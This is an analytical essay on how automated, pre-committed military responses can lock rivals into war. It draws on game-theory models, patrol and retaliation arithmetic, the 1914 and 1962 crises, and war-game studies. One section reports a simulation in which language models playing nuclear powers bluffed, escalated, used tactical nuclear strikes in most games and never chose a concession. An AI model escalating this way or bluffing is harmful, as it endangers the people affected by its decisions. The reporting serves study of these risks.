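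A large first-mover advantage makes it more dangerous for a side to stay passive if its rival is about to move, and more profitable to challenge if the rival is not. The danger matters more than the profit when a side would suffer more from losing its own land than it would enjoy taking the same amount. So when war does little damage and the attacker has a large advantage, each side challenges mainly out of fear of the other.

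If the territory is a matter of national prestige and holding part of it is worth little, a state instead gains more from taking its rival's half than it loses if its own half is taken. The game is then always one of substitutes. Leaders who convince their publics that a territory is indivisible may therefore be turning a dispute into a game of chicken.

Baliga and Sjöström mention that a state could delegate the decision to an agent less averse to conflict than itself. Like Kahn's trigger-happy force, such an agent may make a rival hold back in chicken but gives it a reason to attack in a stag hunt. A large fall in the cost of war, for example after a state builds a strong missile defence, could turn chicken into a stag hunt, and the same tactic would then provoke the rival instead of deterring it.

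The model assumes that a side that does not challenge never starts a war by itself, so two passive sides are always at peace. This assumption is especially doubtful for automated forces, and Baliga and Sjöström note that the result for costly wars depends on it. If the sides feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, rather than land grabs that the victim could accept, even a very costly war with a large first-mover advantage could produce strategic complements. A force programmed to fire when it detects an attack is closer to that case.

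### Disputes that come back

Baliga and Sjöström extend their example to two periods, since most neighbours will still be neighbours after a crisis. Any land that changes hands in the first period becomes the starting point for the second. The side that lost land has more to gain and less to lose by challenging, so it becomes more aggressive. If both sides care about the second period as much as the first, neither challenges in the first. In the second, with no later period to consider, they go back to challenging 20% of the time. A strong state that starts with very little land may still challenge early.

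*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models a dispute over infinitely many periods. In each period, two players divide something worth 1, and each can stay flexible or, for a small loss in payoff, commit to a share of at least half. If their commitments are incompatible, both get nothing in that period. If both stay flexible, they repeat the division from the last period in which they reached one.

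Without that link to the past, players who commit in Pei's model always demand everything, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's. The link makes a concession a precedent that the other player can exploit later. Pei proves that if the players are patient and the cost of commitment is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every period. Each has a reason to commit, because staying flexible to save the cost would tempt the other to demand everything, and that division would then become the precedent for later periods.

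In some equilibria of Pei's model, commitment protects a fair division. Two navies that each commit to patrolling their own half of a strait every season might behave like this. But Pei shows only that such equilibria exist, and the model also has bad ones, including some in which a side that has won everything is soon fighting over it in almost every period. The players survive each clash and bargain again in the next period, which fits a fishing dispute better than a dispute between nuclear powers. By contrast, a war ends the game in Baliga and Sjöström's two-period model.

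### Too much to retreat, too little to deter

In every collision described so far, the sides move without seeing each other's choice. Slantchev shows that two sides can also lock themselves into a war when they take turns and see each other's moves. Each side commits itself by mobilising, or gathering troops and weapons near where a war might be fought. A government must pay for mobilisation whether or not it fights, and mobilising raises its chance of winning. A government that has mobilised is therefore more willing to fight rather than give up.

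In Slantchev's model, a defender holds a territory and decides how much to spend on mobilising. A challenger sees this and either leaves the territory alone or mobilises too. The defender can then give up or resist, and if it resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. The defender doesn't know how much the territory is worth to the challenger, a value that could be anything between 0 and 1. If they fight, each side's chance of winning is close to its share of the total spending.

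In one example the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender, and war would cost the defender 0.2 and the challenger only 0.01. The defender spends 0.25. What happens next depends on the challenger:

| What the territory is worth to the challenger | What the challenger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.36 | stays out | the defender keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | mobilises enough for a good fight | war |
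| above 0.55 | spends about 0.50 | the defender gives up |

The chance of war is 19%, and it rises to 30% once the challenger has mobilised. The challengers who fight are those who want the territory enough to fight for it, but not enough to pay for a force so large that the defender would give up. In this example, peace can involve more spending on arms than war does.

A challenger that values the territory at 0.5, for example, does best by spending about 0.10, which gives it a 29% chance of winning and an expected gain of about 0.03. The defender can infer exactly how much the challenger values the territory from the size of its force. The defender still resists, because it would lose the 0.25 it has already spent if it gave up, while its expected loss from fighting is only about 0.02. Both sides therefore prefer war to giving way, even though neither has anything left to learn about the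 other.

If the defender had known the challenger's valuation from the start, it would have spent 0.37, and the challenger would have stayed away. Before spending anything, the defender would rather have handed over the territory than fought for it. Spending the money makes its threat real. Under uncertainty, it spends too little to deter this challenger but enough that it no longer wants to retreat. Schelling's warning against binding oneself without making sure the other side is still free therefore applies even when the sides take turns.

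The sides in Slantchev's model can't bargain, which he calls a limitation. A bargaining range exists just before the war in this example. If the territory were divisible, the defender would prefer any share above about 38% to fighting, and the challenger any share above about 27%. Mobilisation has made each side unwilling to give up the whole territory, but both would accept a compromise proposed in time.

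### Which models fit automated forces

| Model | What binds a side | How war comes about | What could still stop the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two public promises | political penalties at home | both promise too much | a leader willing to take the penalty |
| Two irrevocable orders | the order itself | both move without knowing the other has | nothing |
| Mobilisation in turn | money already spent and a better chance of winning | the defender misjudges the challenger | a compromise, or a rival with a much larger force |
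| Repeated division | the commitment itself, for one period | incompatible demands | nothing in that period, but the sides bargain again |

The uncrewed picket most resembles Baliga and Sjöström's irrevocable order, but their order is to advance. Their defender can always concede, which prevents most of the wars. In the example with a 4% chance of war, one side gives way in a further 32% of cases. A picket that fires on anyone who crosses the line removes the option to concede.

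Automating defences can lower or raise the chance of war, depending on whether the other side knows about it. Suppose both states in Baliga and Sjöström's example have automated their defences, so that any challenge means war. If both know this, a challenger's expected payoff is −0.75 minus the cost of challenging, so neither state challenges and the chance of war falls from 4% to zero. If each has kept its system secret, each still expects the other to concede and challenges 20% of the time. War then follows if at least one state challenges, which happens 36% of the time.

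Known automated defences reduce the chance of war to zero in every row of the table of war costs except the one where θ is 0.4. In that row, a side that moves first wins 90% of the time, so attacking a passive neighbour is worth 0.05 before the cost of challenging, even though the neighbour is certain to fight. Each side challenges about 8% of the time, partly out of fear that the other will. The chance of war is about 15%, compared with 8.7% when the victim could still concede.

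Automating the defence can also make war more likely in Slantchev's example. A challenger who wants the territory badly enough can mobilise a force so large that resistance is pointless. A government would then abandon its commitment to fight, but a picket without a receiver would fire anyway. If the defender still spent 0.25, every challenger who valued the territory at more than 0.36 would end up at war, and the chance of war would rise from 19% to 64%.

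## How two pre-programmed responses lock together

Most threats that a government could automate are conditional, taking the form "if you do X, my forces do Y." The uncrewed picket, for example, fires only if a foreign warship crosses its line. Two drivers without steering wheels will certainly crash, because each holds course whatever the other does, but two conditional rules can be in force for years without either side firing.

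Whether two pre-programmed responses lock together depends on whether their rules are compatible. Two rules are compatible if, in some situation, both sides' forces can carry out their orders without triggering either rule. If the rules are incompatible, carrying out both sets of orders always triggers at least one of them.

### Two patrols in a strait

Suppose a strait is 100 km wide, with state A on the west coast and state B on the east. Each state sends out uncrewed boats with standing orders to patrol as far as a certain line and to fire on any of the other state's boats that cross it. All distances are measured from A's coast.

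If A's line is at 45 km and B's is at 55 km, A's boats keep to the western 45 km and B's boats to the eastern 45 km, with 10 km of empty water between them. Even if both governments built their boats without receivers and so gave up all control over them, nothing triggers the boats to fire.

Now suppose that each government wants more of the strait and moves its line 15 km forward before switching its boats on, A's to 60 km and B's to 40 km. Both governments claim the strip between 40 and 60 km. Each side's boats have orders to patrol the strip and fire on the other's boats there, so the two sides will fight as soon as they meet. Each government can still describe its rule as defensive.

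| A's line | B's line | Between the lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km | 55 km | 10 km gap | no shots |
| 60 km | 55 km | 5 km overlap | fight |
| 60 km | 40 km | 20 km overlap | fight |
| 45 km | 55 km | 10 km gap, but position errors add up to more than 10 km | fight |

As the second row shows, A can create an overlap by itself, without any change to B's rule.

The overlap leads to a fight only because the orders also send boats into the strip. If both governments ordered their boats to fire on intruders in the strip but not to enter it, the strip would stay empty. The two irrevocable orders in Baliga and Sjöström's model likewise collide because both sides send troops to occupy the same land.

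While the gap exists, neither government can find out by watching exactly where the other's firing line is, because nobody crosses it. A can see that B's boats turn back at 55 km, but not whether they would fire on a boat at 56 km or only on one at 70 km. A may take B's silence for tolerance and move its patrols forward a few kilometres at a time until one draws fire.

Errors in measuring position can also close the gap. Say one of B's boats means to patrol at 55 km, but its navigation is 6 km out and it is really at 49 km. One of A's boats then measures the position of B's boat with a further error of 5 km in the same direction and puts it at 44 km, a kilometre inside A's line. A's boat fires, though neither error alone would have caused it to.

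Suppose someone is interfering with satellite navigation, and the navigation and measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 3 km. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they add up to more than 10 km in the dangerous direction 0.9% of the time. Either side's boats can make this mistake, so the chance of a shot is about 1.8% each time two boats meet at the edges of their patrols. If they meet once a day, a shot within 38 days is more likely than not. With the same errors, a 20 km gap would reduce the chance of a shot to about 1 in 400,000 per meeting.

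The second figure is reassuring only if the errors are independent. A wrong map, or a jammer that shifts every position by 12 km, affects all the boats at once and in the same direction. A bell curve fitted to ordinary errors doesn't show how likely such a shared error is.

### After the first shot

Whether one shot leads to war depends partly on how each side's program responds to an attack. Suppose each responds with a fixed multiple of the damage from the last strike, and the first strike does one unit of damage.

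| Multiple | Size of the fifth reply | Size of the tenth reply | Total damage, including the first blow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 171 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

If each reply does 0.8 times the damage of the strike before it, an exchange that starts with one unit of damage fades out, and the total would never exceed 5 units however long it lasted. If each reply does 1.5 times the damage, the tenth reply does about 58 units.

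When the two sides use different multiples, the blows grow if the product of the multiples is greater than 1. If A answers each blow with one 1.5 times as large and B with one 0.8 times as large, the product is 1.2, and the tenth reply is about 2.5 times as large as the first blow. B would have to answer each blow with one less than two-thirds as large to make the exchange fade, so B can't stop the growth by being only a little milder than A.

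Even a rule of exact retaliation can escalate. If each side's sensors overestimate its own losses by 20%, each reply is 1.2 times the blow it answers, and the tenth reply is about six times the first blow. Rounding can also keep an exchange from shrinking. If both sides are programmed to return 80% of the missiles they receive, rounded up to a whole missile, any exchange that starts with one to four missiles stays at that size until one side runs out.

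The government with the picket needed half an hour to get a recall signal through. If each reply takes two minutes, including the missile's flight, the boats fire fifteen replies before the signal arrives. If each reply is 1.5 times the size of the attack before it, starting from one unit, the fifteenth is 438 units. If each reply took ten minutes, the signal would arrive with the third, which is only 3.4 units.

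The boats would probably run out of missiles before a recall signal arrived. If one unit is one missile and each side's patrol carries 40, the side that fired first will not have enough missiles to deliver the eighth reply in full, 16 minutes into the exchange. A recall signal that arrives after half an hour is too late to save any of the boats' missiles. It can only keep other forces out of the fight, which may still matter a great deal.

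Some military writers expect whole wars to go this way. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes the idea that combat could become too fast for people to control, which Chinese scholars have called a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans "hyperwar". Leaders might then lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports similar fears of "flash wars" and of unintended escalation caused by the speed of autonomous weapons. These are hypotheses about future forces, and the arithmetic qualifies them, because speed is much less dangerous when each reply is smaller than the last.

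### Collision, malfunction and first strike

A fight between two sets of uncrewed boats looks much the same from the outside whatever caused it, but two questions help to tell the causes apart.

| | Did the forces do what their owners had ordered? | Did a government want the fight when it began? |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in collision | yes | no |
| Malfunction | no | no |
| Deliberate first strike | yes | yes |

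Better sensors or software could prevent a malfunction, but they would not help A and B if their lines overlapped, because the boats would be working as designed. A government that deliberately strikes first needs no trigger, because it prefers fighting to waiting.

Real fights can fall between these types. When position errors close the gap in the strait, the first shot is a malfunction. The other side's boats then return fire as programmed, in response to a real attack. If both governments want to stop by then, the malfunction has become a locked-in collision. A government could also move its line forward because it expected a fight and wanted to blame the machines. That first strike would look like a locked-in collision to an outsider who saw only the boats' logs.

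### The mobilisation plans of July 1914

Historians have argued for a century about one such case, the crisis of July 1914. Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of the heir to its throne. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. Each of these great powers had a plan to mobilise, which meant calling up its reserves and moving them to the border by rail.

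Germany's Schlieffen Plan depended on speed. Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, so it intended to defeat France before the Russian army was ready. The plan would fail if Russia got too far ahead with its preparations. One can write the two countries' policies as rules: if Austria-Hungary attacks Serbia, Russia mobilises; if Russia mobilises, Germany attacks in the west. Both countries could follow these rules without going to war as long as Austria-Hungary left Serbia alone, but it declared war on Serbia on 28 July.

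The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". According to paulham's summary in *War by train timetable*, Taylor argued that railway schedules "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. Stopping the trains was technically possible but difficult, because when one country sent its trains, it would provoke the enemy to send its own.

Schelling had made a similar argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long passages of it. A country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one, so its enemy could not tell which it was doing. Russia's position was especially awkward. Full mobilisation might be a sensible precaution against a German attack, but it would threaten Germany. Mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would not threaten Germany, but Russia couldn't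 convert a partial mobilisation into a full one and would be exposed if Germany attacked anyway.

Schelling compared this with bombers that take off on a warning of attack. They should fly straight toward their targets, because circling wastes fuel they would need in a war. If their commanders call them back, they land with tired crews and little fuel, and are less ready than if they had never left. A government may therefore hesitate to recall its forces even when the recall signal works. It could hesitate to recall the patrols in the strait for the same reason if their boats had to return to port together to refuel.

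*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins, presents conflicting views on how much of this happened. The historian Marc Trachtenberg stresses the Russian government's decisions on 24 and 25 July, several days before it ordered general mobilisation. It began preparations that would let it mobilise faster later, and hoped to keep them secret, but the Germans found out. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse every day.

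For most of this time Germany's political leaders thought Russia was bluffing. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, changed course only on 29 July, when he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, promised to support any reasonable German proposal and to stay out of the war if France and Russia rejected it, but by then it was too late.

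Trachtenberg considers the claim that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process "largely correct", but objects that the military measures had started that process. Bethmann became interested in a settlement because the preparations had convinced him that Russia was serious. If Russia had held back to give diplomacy more time, Germany might have gone on assuming that Russia was bluffing. Trachtenberg also distrusts the version in Barbara Tuchman's popular history because it excuses the leaders by claiming that "the pull of military schedules" dragged them into war against their will.

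Other historians deny that the schedules mattered much. In the same forum, according to the introduction by the political scientist Robert Jervis, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected to be weaker once Russia had rearmed. On this view, the order in which the armies mobilised matters little. Stephen Schuker largely agrees with Copeland. Fritz Fischer had already claimed that Germany's leaders were waiting for Russia to mobilise first so that they could blame it for the war. Hamilton and Herwig argue in *War Planning 1914* that small groups of leaders chose war and only then considered which plan to use. Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that later scholarship has generally challenged the idea that strict adherence to schedules caused the war.

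If Copeland is right, July 1914 was closer to a deliberate first strike than to a locked-in collision. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". The best evidence against Copeland's view is Bethmann's demand on 30 July that Austria-Hungary negotiate, which a chancellor who simply wanted a war had little reason to make. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann was pulled in both directions, which fits the evidence better than either extreme.

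Even on Taylor's account, people gave every order to mobilise and could have refused, so the plans were weaker commitments than boats without receivers. The leaders also had days to act rather than minutes. They lost most of that time because Germany took Russia's threat for a bluff, and the trains used up only the rest. A faster recall signal would not have helped a government that did not yet believe it was in danger.

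### The border posts of China and India

China and India gradually closed the gap between their forces in the Himalayas. They disputed Aksai Chin, a high plateau at the western end of their border, and in the east they disputed the McMahon Line, which India regarded as the legal frontier. In the eastern sector, an Indian army rule left a gap between the forces, like the empty water in the strait. It barred all but defensive patrols within two to three miles of the line, according to the Henderson Brooks Report, the army's secret inquiry into India's defeat in 1962 (quoted in Shukla 2014).

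India gave up this restraint when it adopted the Forward Policy. Mastro dates the policy to 1959, while Jensen's *A Game of Chess and a Battle of Wits* (2012) places the decision in late 1961. The policy required Indian patrols to move into the gaps between Chinese posts while avoiding clashes. According to Mastro, India wanted to block further Chinese advances and gain a presence it could later use to bargain for a Chinese withdrawal. India set up 43 strong points in the west in the three years before the war. In the east, a January 1962 order moved 56 platoons up to the McMahon Line.

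India's orders made sense if the Chinese army would tolerate the new posts. An article in the Indian Defence Review says India expected this, partly because of the two countries' historical relations and partly because it thought world opinion would restrain China. The posts had no strong bases behind them. Jensen describes small, lightly armed groups deep inside disputed territory by the middle of 1962. Garver writes in *China's Decision for War with India in 1962* that the Chinese saw India as seizing territory piece by piece.

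Shukla reports that the inquiry found Indian troops had accidentally set up Dhola Post, the post that set off the war, on China's side of the McMahon Line. For 52 years India had maintained that China committed aggression by attacking the post. Like B's boat in the strait, the post was over the line because of a mistake about position, and the gap that might have made the mistake harmless was gone.

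On 8 September 1962, according to another article in the Indian Defence Review, about forty Chinese soldiers crossed the river near Dhola, almost surrounded the post and destroyed two bridges. India rushed a brigade to the river and planned to clear the Chinese from the ridge above it, still expecting no violent response. China attacked in force on 20 October.

It is less certain that the posts caused the war. Whiting (1975) disputes that the war was inevitable, since there had been no serious incidents between 1959 and 1962, and reports the journalist Neville Maxwell's view that the Forward Policy was the main cause. Garver holds both sides responsible. The American analyst Bruce Riedel, cited by Scroll.in, thinks Mao Zedong probably decided as early as 1959 to take firm action against India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. If so, China already had reasons to want a war, and the posts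 gave it an occasion.

The Henderson Brooks Report can't settle this. Manoj Joshi points out on the blog mjoshi (2014) that its two authors had no access to the papers of the prime minister's office, the defence ministry or army headquarters. Their evidence came from the regional commands, so the report is better on where the posts were than on what the government expected them to achieve.

The case supports one part of the argument about incompatible rules but offers little evidence on the other. One army dropped a rule that had kept the two apart, both then had orders to hold the same ground, and India's leaders misjudged how China would respond. But no response was automatic. Six weeks passed between the encirclement of Dhola and the main Chinese attack, long enough for either government to pull its troops back. The Chinese leaders used the time to prepare, so the attack looks more like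 a decision to fight than something they were locked into.

### People at the controls

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which human players put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

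This is close to the steering-wheel tactic, except that a player can turn a setting down again. If both sides turn it up to look determined, each also makes its forces more likely to react to something the other did not mean as a challenge. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. In the strait, a boat from B that slows down and turns away at 44 km would still be inside A's line, and A's boats would fire on it.

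RAND's findings on crewed forces only partly support Leys's worry about replacing American soldiers in Korea with robots. The game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that allies and opponents may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. One war game can show that people will use autonomy as a signal and that this can go wrong, but not how often.

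### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's February 2026 study had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One power had more warheads (1,944 against 347) and the other had a larger army (140 divisions against 16). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

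On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could bluff. Both sides chose their actions at the same time from a list of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game.

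The simulation included accidents. When a model took a nuclear-level action, such as a nuclear threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would raise the action by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action knew this was an accident, and its opponent saw just the harsher action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

Threats rarely made opponents back down. The other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18% of the time after nuclear weapons were actually used. Payne found tactical nuclear strikes, which target forces on the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

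Payne also reports that when both sides found each other's threats credible, they escalated faster instead of holding back. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played its own copy:

| Model playing itself | Credibility of each side | First nuclear-level action | Length of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | high | turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | high | turn 6 | 40 turns |
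| Gemini 3 Flash | low | turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne calls the Claude game a "credibility trap", in which each side believed the other's threats and concluded that it had to go further. On turn 5, one of the Claude players described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral. It then chose multiple nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show every rival that pressure worked.

The claim that mutual credibility speeds up escalation rests on a single game, and the other two make it hard to generalise. The GPT-5.2 players were just as credible to each other, but in the full 40 turns neither did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The Gemini players, who trusted each other's signals least, reached the nuclear level soonest. The scenarios also differed. The Claude players were a rising power and a declining one, while the GPT-5.2 players faced a test of their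 alliances. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, so the choice of model clearly mattered.

Models also behaved very differently depending on the setting. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. With a fixed final turn, it won 75% of its games and twice ended up in all-out nuclear war. Both times it had chosen a lesser nuclear action, which it described in one case as "controlled", and the accident rule escalated that action to all-out war. By the test used for the boats in the strait, those wars began as malfunctions, though the model had already taken steps that left little room for error.

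Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may play differently. The scoring may also have encouraged escalation, because a side lost territory if it held back while its opponent pressed on.

The models could back down on any turn. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest option they did choose, a return to the positions before the crisis, made up 6.9% of all actions. The study therefore tests what happens when two sides believe each other's threats but can still withdraw them. To test threats that cannot be withdrawn, an experimenter would have to let a model hand its next several turns to a fixed rule, show the rule to its opponent, and see whether the opponent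 gave way or had already written a rule of its own.

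## Whether the advantage of binding first creates a race to automate

In most of the models so far, both sides already have the power to bind themselves when their dispute begins. A real government has to build that power years earlier and then decide when to use it. If the side that binds first wins, each government has a reason to get there before its rival, and two governments in a hurry may both bind themselves before either learns what the other has done. The argument that this leads to a race to automate has four premises and a conclusion:

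1. The side that binds itself first wins the crisis.
2. Automation binds a side faster or more firmly than other means.
3. The rival will notice in time to give way.
4. A side that waits may find that its rival has bound itself first.
5. Each side should therefore automate its response as early as it can.

### When binding first pays

In chicken with C at 10, a side that binds itself alone gains 1.1 over the mixed equilibrium. In a stag hunt, it gives up the peace that both sides like best, so a government that thinks it is in one has no reason to hurry. In some contests, rivals wait instead of racing because moving first is less attractive. Van Damme and Hurkens (1998), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, study two firms that compete by setting prices, and each would rather see the other's price before setting its own.

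But a government can seldom be sure which game it is in, and suspecting that it is in a game of chicken may be enough to make it want the option of binding itself. It can want this option even without a military advantage. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, moving first improves a side's chance of winning the war, whereas a side that binds itself first hopes that its rival will give way and there will be no war. A government has to weigh this gain against any backlash abroad, such as the one Schwartz and Horowitz found against open nuclear threats.

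### Fast or firm

A leader can make a promise on television within the hour, but can also break it. Moving an army to the border is harder to reverse but takes weeks. Automation looks attractive because a government that has already built the system could switch it on in minutes and be bound more firmly than by a speech.

Speed and firmness tend to conflict. If one command switches the boats on, another can usually switch them off. Engineers can prevent this by leaving out the receivers, but they have to do it in port, which is hard after a crisis has started. A program that ignores all commands for 72 hours after activation would be both fast and firm. Leys's weapons that cut contact when they begin to strike are a milder version.

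The main obstacle to such a program is that commanders don't want it. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, lists the military's desire for effective control over its forces among the incentives against handing decisions to machines. American policy also requires AI systems to be controllable. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum NSPM-11 sets this requirement, which means that people must be able to monitor and correct the systems. A navy that followed this rule could hardly send out boats that ignored its orders. But a government can change its own rules, and in a crisis it might see doing so as the way to convince its rival that it was committed.

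### Being noticed, and being second

As with the steering wheel, binding first helps only if the rival sees the commitment and believes it. A government might film a test in which the boats ignore a recall signal. If the rival dismisses the film as propaganda, the government has bound itself without gaining an advantage.

That weakens the advantage of binding first, but it does not make binding safer. A government may bind itself because it wrongly believes its film will convince people.

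A side that binds second has to yield, but a side that rushes to bind first risks a collision. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996, journal version 1999) trace this trade-off to Schelling, who saw that a player might not commit for fear that the opponent would commit too. Waiting also gives a side time to learn. Van Damme and Hurkens describe work by Sadanand and Sadanand on firms that are unsure about demand. In the equilibrium where both firms behave alike, they commit early if there is no uncertainty and wait if there is a lot. Governments usually know least about each other's aims at the start of a crisis, when the pressure to bind first is supposed to be strongest.

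The advice to automate early is therefore sound only for a government that thinks its rival will notice quickly, believe what it sees, and probably not bind itself in the meantime.

### How haste produces collisions

A simple calculation shows how dangerous haste can be. Suppose each of two governments picks a random moment within a window of length W to bind itself, but gives way if it notices before then that the other has done so. Each government takes a time d to notice the other's act. They collide if the moments they picked are less than d apart.

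Each pair of moments is a point in a square of side W, with A's moment along one side and B's along the other. The pairs whose moments are at least d apart fill two triangles in opposite corners, which together make a smaller square of side W − d. The governments therefore avoid a collision with probability (1 − d/W)² and collide with probability 1 − (1 − d/W)².

| Time to notice (d) | Window (W) | Chance of collision | Each side's average payoff (C = 10) |
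|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 8% | −0.8 |
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 16% | −1.6 |
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 31% | −3.1 |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 75% | −7.5 |
| 5 minutes | 2 hours | 8% | −0.8 |

The governments have less time in the fourth row than in the first, but they are no more hostile. The result depends on the ratio of d, the time to notice, to W, the window, so a two-hour window with five minutes to notice is as safe as a 24-hour window with an hour to notice. With an hour's delay, the average payoff falls below −1, the payoff for giving way at the start, once the window is shorter than about 19.5 hours.

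This is not an equilibrium model, because a government that knew its rival was acting at random would not do the same. With a 24-hour window, it would do best to bind itself at once, for an average payoff of 0.54. If both governments reasoned this way, they would collide every time. With a two-hour window, binding at once would give an average payoff of −4.5, so it would not bind at all. In general, when C is 10, if the two sides collide more than 10% of the time, at least one would have done better to give way at the start.

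The 75% in the table therefore applies to governments that don't do this calculation during the crisis, perhaps because they decided earlier. Suppose each navy wrote its war plan in a calm year, and each plan says to activate the boats when the other fleet puts to sea. If both fleets sail on the same morning, the window may still be only an hour or two.

The calculation also complicates the race argument, because the incentive to bind early is strongest when the rival would notice the commitment quickly, which is also when collisions are least likely. When the rival would notice slowly, binding early brings little advantage, and governments that do it anyway are the most likely to collide.

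### Models in which the sides choose when to commit

*A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models two rational players who choose for themselves when to commit. Each announces the action they will take at a fixed deadline. They can change their plans as often as they like, but the penalty for changing grows over time, until near the deadline it exceeds anything a player could gain. The players become committed gradually, and neither has the right to go first.

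Caruana and Einav prove that when each player has two options, there is almost always only one equilibrium, and it does not depend on who moves when, provided both can revise their plans often enough. Their method can be applied to a game of chicken in which A would lose 10 in a crash, B would lose 8, and either would lose 1 by yielding. If both are holding course, yielding improves A's payoff by 9 and B's by 7, minus a penalty of t for changing course after t hours. After seven hours B no longer gains by yielding, but A still does for another two hours. A can see from the start that it will be the one to yield, so it yields immediately, before the penalty grows.

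In this theory, the side with less to gain from giving way wins, and nobody collides. Caruana and Einav cite the contest between Boeing and Airbus over a very large airliner. Both companies had committed resources to one, but Boeing backed off and Airbus launched the A380. A new plane of that size would have competed most closely with Boeing's own 747, so Boeing had more reason to stay out.

Automation could change who wins. If A's penalty for changing course rises twice as fast as B's, A is locked in after four and a half hours while B is still free, so B has to yield. B can respond by increasing its own penalty for retreating. The two sides then compete over how they design their forces rather than when they bind, each trying to make its own system harder to call off than the other's.

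A side may also get its way without binding early. In another of Caruana and Einav's examples, an established firm earns 12 if a newcomer stays out of its market and 5 if the newcomer enters unopposed. The newcomer would earn 3 by entering unopposed, but lose 10 in a price war. As long as entering could still be profitable for the newcomer, the firm can afford to respond by fighting, which would drive the newcomer out again. The newcomer therefore stays out, and the firm never has to start a price war. By the same logic, a navy that can activate its boats faster than a frigate can reach the line does not need to activate them in advance.

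Van Damme and Hurkens ask which of two firms will commit to a level of output when one has lower costs. They use a test called risk dominance, which assumes that players who don't know which of two equilibria to expect will settle on the one that is less risky to play. In the simplest games, this is the equilibrium with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone. In a game of chicken, suppose A loses 10 in a crash and B loses 20, both get 0 if neither binds, and if only one binds, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If A binds and B waits, A would be worse off by 1 if it waited instead and B by 19 if it bound instead, so the product is 19. If B binds and A waits, the product is 1 × 9, or 9. The risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore the one in which A binds.

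This agrees with Caruana and Einav's result and is more believable than the mixed equilibrium, in which the side with more to lose holds firm more often. In van Damme and Hurkens's own game, the low-cost firm commits because it gains more from leading and loses less if both commit.

Their result reverses when the firms have two chances to commit. In terms of the example, everyone expects A to bind at the last chance, so A can safely wait at the first. B knows this and can bind at the first chance without risk. With three chances, A binds at the first. One side always binds as early as possible, which supports part of the race argument, but only one side binds, so they never collide. Van Damme and Hurkens regard this alternation between A and B as a sign that the model handles repeated chances to commit poorly.

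Both theories rely on one side having visibly less to lose. When rivals are exactly matched, Caruana and Einav's answer can depend on who happens to move when, and van Damme and Hurkens find that the players act partly at random. Both theories also assume that each side sees the other's earlier moves and knows its payoffs. Two governments that take an hour to notice each other's moves, and disagree about who would suffer more in a war, meet neither assumption.

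### Building the system and switching it on

A race to build automated forces would be slow and mostly visible. Scharre describes the adoption of a military technology as a series of stages, from research and prototypes to production, testing and use in the field. The American F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment. A rival would have years to count ships and factories, and could respond by building, protesting or negotiating. If it chose to build, the simultaneous buildup would not itself cause a collision.

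A state can switch the system on in minutes, and a rival may see nothing. Satellites can photograph a boat but not the software that determines whether it obeys a recall signal.

A government also has good reason to build early and switch on late. Suppose a serious crisis comes once every 20 years, and being the only side with an active system is worth 1.1 when it does, or 0.055 a year on average. If the system stays on all the time, the risk of an accidental war, counted as a loss of 10, outweighs that benefit once its yearly chance passes 0.55%. A cautious government will therefore keep its boats switched off until a crisis starts. If its rival is equally cautious, both will activate their boats in the same few hours, which is the case in the table where collisions are most likely.

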